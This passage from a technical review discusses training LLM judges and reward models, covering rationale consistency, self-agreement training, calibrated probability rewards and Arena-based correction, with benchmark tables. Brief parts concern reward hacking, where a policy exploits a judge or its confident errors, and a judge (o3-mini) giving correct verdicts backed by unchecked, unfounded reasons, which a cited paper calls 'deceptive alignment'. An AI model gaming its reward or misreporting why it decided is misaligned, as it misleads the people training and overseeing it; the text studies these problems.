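| Qwen3-8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
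| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

*R-Align* shows the last policy's result only in plots, and 54.8 is the value that reproduces the published correlations. Those correlations are therefore based on these seven reward models, two of which were trained on the property that F-Score measures.

| Pearson correlation with policy average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
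|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| F-Score | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| F-Score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

F-Score is the better predictor on every benchmark, but label accuracy looks poor mainly because of RRM-32B. With seven models, the 95% interval on HelpSteer3 is 0.68 to 0.99 for F-Score and −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy, so much of even the large gap in the first column could be due to chance. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score by 4.4 points, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better than before. The two reward models trained on reasons produced the best policy at each size, which is more direct evidence that better reasons help.

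It is less clear that the reasons need to come from people. F-Score correlated most strongly on PPE, where Gemini wrote the reasons from the human label alone. Perhaps a strong language model's explanation of a human choice is good enough, or perhaps F-Score partly measures how closely a reward model resembles Gemini. The policies also gained most on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models grade the answers.

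### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure called rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into lists of three to seven separate reasons. The judge being tested lists five reasons of its own before giving its verdict. Another language model scores how fully each human reason appears in the judge's list, from 0 to 1, and may use each of the judge's reasons only once. If S_k is the highest total score for pair k and n_k is the number of human reasons, then

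rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k.

The restriction to one match stops a judge from covering several human reasons with one broad statement.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The four human reasons are that answer A omits the name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, correctly prefer B. The reasons from o3 match three of the four, for a score of 75%. o3-mini scores 0% because it praises B's emojis and, without checking the length, credits B for having "Under 100 Characters" in a heading.

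Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which language model does the matching, since scores from two of them agreed closely (R² = 0.983).

The paper calls o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real goals from its developers, which nothing in the test suggests. A low score might not mean poor judgement, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only faults from the human comments. A judge that lists an answer's merits will therefore score badly even if those merits persuaded people. A high score could also mislead, since a language model can write a sensible critique that had little to do with its verdict.

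To train better judges, the researchers multiplied two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict makes the total reward 0 however good the reasons are. The second is average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its critiques.

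Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. In the preprint of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Some of that fall is expected because the reference lists contain only faults.

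The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train a policy and tested it on Arena Hard v2:

| Judge used in training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The improvement in creative writing is well outside the reported confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. As with Contrast Instructions, there is only one policy of each kind.

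A second Alibaba team got a similar result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gave a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques resembled the human ones. Four language models compared the resulting policy with one trained by a verdict-only judge, and it won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the lead.

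### Reasoning alone is not enough

The benefit in these experiments comes from matching the reference reasons, since having a judge reason before its verdict can make it less useful for training policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of stories to compare judges that reason first with judges that only name the better answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings. In the main comparison, where judges and policies had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

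The reasoning judges were trained only on whether their verdicts were right, so their reasons may have deteriorated as in the other studies, though Raychev and colleagues did not measure this. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different algorithms. The reference reward was a verdict-only model, which may favour policies trained by verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

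### Training a judge to agree with itself

Human reasons are expensive to collect. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests replacing both human verdicts and human reasons with the model's agreement with itself.

To compute the answer reward, the model judges a pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The average verdict is added to the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, for an average of −0.25, but two of three earlier labels favoured the second, for an average of 0.33. The sum is positive, so the second answer is treated as correct. Verdicts that match the new label earn +1 and the others −1. If the sum is zero, there is no reward.

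The critique reward adds 0.1 to a matching verdict if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the other seven. The table shows accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
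| Majority vote of current verdicts | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM, answer reward only | 84.9 | 64.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without earlier labels | 84.3 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 70.4 |

ConsistRM did better on average than training on human labels, and for three other starting models it led by 1.2 to 1.6 points. But only ConsistRM had the critique reward, so this doesn't show that the model's own labels are better than human ones. With the answer reward alone, ConsistRM came slightly behind human labels for Qwen3-8B and slightly ahead for Qwen3-4B.

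ConsistRM also relied on human labels to choose its training data, although the self-training itself did not use them. According to the appendix, Liang and colleagues removed every training pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts matched the human label.

They report that the model's own labels matched the human ones 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% near the end. Both figures are surprisingly high, because Qwen3 models of similar size matched only 73% to 74% of HelpSteer3's labels in *R-Align*'s tests, and removing the pairs a model always gets right should leave harder ones.

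### How self-agreement can reinforce an error

Voting strengthens a model's existing tendency, whether or not it is right. If the model picks the human-preferred answer 70% of the time on a given pair, the majority of eight independent verdicts will be right 81% of the time, wrong 6% and tied otherwise. If it picks that answer only 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong 81% of the time, and training will reward the error. Separately trained reward models can also share errors, but here every vote comes from the same model.

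Majority voting lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RMB from 78.8% to 74.2%, although it helped on the other four benchmarks. Without its earlier labels, ConsistRM scored below the untrained model on average. These labels make training more stable, but because the model produced them itself, they can preserve a mistake as easily as a correct judgement.

When all eight verdicts agree, they earn the same answer reward, which therefore has no effect under GRPO, the training algorithm. Only the critique reward still separates the outputs, and GRPO's rescaling turns differences of 0.1 into a full-sized update. If the verdict is wrong, the model then learns to defend it with its most typical critique. (A consistency bonus can also do nothing. Raychev and colleagues gave extra reward to judges that were right in both orders of the answers, but the bonus was the same for every correct output in a group,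 so GRPO almost entirely cancelled it.)

In later stages of training, about 9.5% of ConsistRM's labels contradicted the human labels. Removing these pairs and retraining lowered average accuracy from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the errors did little harm on these benchmarks. But Liang and colleagues did not train a policy, and a policy could learn to exploit a small set of confident errors that hardly affects average accuracy.

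### What human reasons add

Self-agreement can help a model apply what it has learned more reliably, for instance by making its verdict depend less on which answer comes first. Unlike self-agreement, a human comment can reveal that people dislike something the model has learned to favor, even when the model's verdict was correct.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the researchers labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% when it judged the critiques directly, and on 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

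To reduce human annotation, the same team trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match human reasons, and used it on pairs that had only a label. The second model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, unless the team kept updating it with new comparisons against the human critiques.

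## Calibrated Decision Rewards: training on a judge's probabilities

Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that calibration holds only for answers like those in the training data, and a policy drifts away from that data as it learns. To check whether a judge stays calibrated, researchers have to compare its predictions with the true outcomes throughout training. This is easiest when every question has a known answer. In 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor made this comparison on mathematics problems, using a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI.

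### Turning a judgement into a probability

The judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an extra output layer trained to choose among named options. It reads a problem, an answer, and the question of whether the final answer is correct. Without writing any text, it gives a probability to each of two options, "correct" and "incorrect". Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers ask the question in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the average p with Platt scaling, which is temperature scaling plus a shift:

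r = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

The adjusted probability r is the reward. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 answers labelled right or wrong, which gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. The adjustment mainly lowers every probability somewhat. A raw 80%, for example, becomes 71%.

The baseline is Qwen3.8-27B, the language model from which FuturixAI built its judge. It gets the same prompt, the same averaging over orders and its own Platt fit on the same 1,024 answers. Its probabilities come from the softmax, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the ones used here are those for the letters of the two options. The Platt fit lowers the baseline's raw 80% to 55%, a much larger correction than for FuturixAI's judge.

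Agnihotri and Kapoor write that the two judges differ only in the readout, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. When they trained a new output layer on the ordinary model's internal states, its Brier score on one test improved from 0.217 to 0.198, only about halfway to the decision judge's 0.179. The rest of the advantage probably comes from changes inside the model.

### Calibration while the policy trained

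Four other language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, had written the 1,024 labelled answers. After the fit, the researchers froze both judges and used each to train a copy of a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. Each run had 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or 25,600 answers per run. The researchers used an answer key to record which ones were right, but did not give it to either judge.

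| Measured on the policy's answers | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The decision judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them barely changed during training. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the reward would have risen faster than the accuracy. This is good evidence against overoptimisation in this run, though the policy might have learned to exploit the judge in a longer one.

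Both judges' probabilities were too low on average. The gap between average prediction and accuracy, which is the minimum possible ECE, accounts for more than half of each judge's ECE. The probabilities may have been low because only 36% of the labelled answers were right, whereas the policy solved about 45% of even the hardest test problems before any training. Fitting to mostly wrong answers tends to set probabilities too low for a policy that is usually right.

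### A better reward, but not clearly a better policy

The researchers tested the trained policies on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and on two years of problems from AIME, a harder competition. They also trained one policy with random rewards and one with the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
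| None (starting policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Decision judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

On MATH500, the policy trained with the decision judge did about as well as the one trained with the answer key. It scored 1.3 points higher than the softmax judge's policy, but the 95% interval for that difference is −0.5 to 3.1, and each policy was trained only once. Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy was slightly ahead. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore make no claim about which judge trains the better policy. A judge with almost twice the calibration error still produced about 70% of the gain from training with the answer key.

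Their explanation is that in 57% of the groups of eight answers, the policy got all eight right or all eight wrong. The policy can learn little from such a group with either judge, just as it learns little from prompts on which all its answers score alike. The decision judge's better ranking could therefore affect only a minority of updates. In groups with a single right answer, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge.

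The training algorithm may be another reason. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, underrating all eight answers by the same amount doesn't change the update. The judge's caution affects the update only if it underrates right answers by more than wrong ones, which narrows the margin between them. The researchers did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the margin still affected the update.

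Even a clear difference between the policies would not have shown that calibration caused it, because the decision judge also ranked answers better. A cleaner experiment would train one policy on the decision judge's raw probabilities and another on its Platt-fitted ones. The fit doesn't change the order of the answers, so any difference would come from calibration. This would be useful because ECE hardly predicted policy quality in Wen and colleagues' simulation.

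A more dramatic result from software engineering has the same problem. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent's work would pass its tests. Two early versions improved best-of-N results by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with one improved smoothly, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had about three times the other's ECE, but its AUROC was also 0.095 lower, so its worse ranking may have caused the collapse.

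Shum and colleagues also trained two reward models on different mixes of data, one with two successful attempts for every failure and the other with eight failures for every success. On one coding agent's work, the first had an ECE of 0.121 and the second 0.541, but their AUROCs were 0.755 and 0.738, and best-of-32 solved 71.0% and 70.6% of the tasks. Training a policy with each model would therefore come much closer to isolating the effect of calibration.

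### Harder problems and other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained policies on only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Here the decision judge's reward included partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were, and its ECE rose to 0.11. The judge still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

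The error had changed direction, which fits the idea that the judge's probabilities depend on the share of right answers among its labelled examples. That share was 36%, lower than in the full problem set but higher than in this one. Calibration can fail when the questions get harder, even if the subject and the starting policy stay the same. The researchers suggest refitting the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, so it still needs new labels when conditions change.

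The mathematics fit lowered the decision judge's ECE on general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and code, but raised the softmax judge's ECE on all four. The decision judge was still overconfident on code. Only 74% of the programs to which it gave a probability above 90% were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced its ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

The main limit for the proxy question is that all these labels record correctness. They show that the judge can predict whether an answer matches the key, but not whether it can predict how many people would prefer one correct answer to another. On benchmarks of preference pairs, the decision judge had worse Brier scores than an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, after both were calibrated with 100 labels. It scored 0.160 against 0.079 on RM-Bench and 0.214 against 0.153 on RewardBench 2. On answers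 with checkable results, the decision judge did better, at 0.184 against 0.217.

### How well calibrated are recent reward models?

Most other recent studies measure calibration on a fixed benchmark. Thies and colleagues, who found that well-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 tend to be accurate, though not always, needed a way to turn four scores into probabilities. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers:

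P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j).

Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give the first answer a probability of 71%. The appendix prints this formula without the exponentials, which would give 50%. If the calculation also left them out, adding 5 to every score would lower the first answer's probability from 50% to 31%, so the reported ECE would depend on the arbitrary constants in the scores. However, r in the printed formula may stand for the exponentiated score.

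Here too, a reward model that gives every answer the same 25% probability has an ECE of zero. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained policies to future work.

A low ECE can also reflect how researchers choose their models. All four methods in *RewardUQ* had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, but the researchers had first kept only training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The smaller models were still slightly overconfident in their high-confidence predictions on RewardBench. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on ordinary users' interactions with chatbots, fits Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and measures ECE on the other half. This tests how well calibrated the scores can become with labels from the same benchmark, which is easier than being calibrated on unfamiliar data.

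One of the lowest figures comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is

Σ P(A gets rating s) · P(B gets a rating below s).

The researchers then trained the model further with labels that sort answers into good (rated 7–9), normal (4–6) and bad (1–3). The table gives their RewardBench results for models with 32 billion parameters.

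| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained on pairs and quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

These accuracies probably measure how often the model puts an answer in the right quality tier, rather than ordinary pairwise accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, the second model scores 91.3 on RewardBench and the third 88.9, so the quality labels slightly lowered the usual benchmark score. GPT-4o and people verified the labels for this test, while the training labels came from an AI system with some manual correction. An ECE of 5.18% therefore shows good agreement with a partly automated grading scheme, which may differ from how often people would choose one answer over another.

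### CHARM: matching Chatbot Arena's win rates

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use existing human votes. They had five public reward models score many language models' answers to 805 prompts and compared the average scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. The two were strongly correlated, but the reward models overrated some language models. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference pairs, sometimes scored higher than models that voters liked much better. Other overrated models had also undergone preference training. This pattern is worrying for anyone training a policy because it suggests that reward models overrate the kind of answers that preference training produces.

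The correction starts from the win rate implied by two language models' Arena ratings:

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

Zhu and colleagues generated answers to 20,000 prompts with the overrated Gemma model and with GPT-4o mini. They then looked for a single number Δ to add to all of Gemma's scores so that

average of σ(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o mini's score) = expected win rate.

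Finally, they relabelled each pair according to the adjusted scores and trained the reward model on the new labels. Their mismatch degree measures how much correction a reward model needs. It is the gap between the reward model's win rate and the win rate expected from the ratings, divided by the larger of the expected win rate and its complement. If the ratings imply a 40% win rate for Gemma and the reward model gives it 80%, the mismatch degree is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

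The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench, including a control in which the researchers trained each reward model on its own uncorrected labels.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Own labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
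| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The gains over the control were small, averaging about 0.6 points. The largest improvement was on chat prompts, where Skywork rose from 68.7 to 73.9. BTRM, which had little bias to correct, ended slightly below its original score.

The correction also brought Skywork's win rates closer to those implied by the Arena ratings. This happened for the two language models used in the fit, as expected, and also for two that were not, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large. The improvement for the second pair is better evidence that the method corrects a general bias.

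Matching win rates is a weak form of agreement with people, however. A reward model that predicted the same probability for every pair of Gemma and GPT-4o mini answers could match their overall win rate without knowing which answers voters prefer. Similarly, the correction reverses the pairs in which Gemma's lead was smallest, but these may not be the pairs where voters would have chosen GPT-4o mini. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's ranking of language models, which is also based on win rates, did not predict how people would vote on the policies trained with it.

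The corrected labels may introduce new biases. In Skywork's original labels, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones. After the correction the ratio was 0.61, so the correction had reversed the bias towards emojis. The mismatch also varied with the type of prompt, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. A reward model that looks well calibrated on mathematics could therefore be badly calibrated elsewhere.

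Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, once on labels from the original Skywork reward model and once on labels from the corrected one. On IFEval's more lenient measure of how often a model follows individual instructions, the policy scored 72.1% before training, 72.3% with the original reward model and 74.5% with the corrected one. On the stricter version, the scores were 67.5%, 67.9% and 68.5%. The policy followed instructions better after training, but IFEval doesn't measure whether people preferred its answers.
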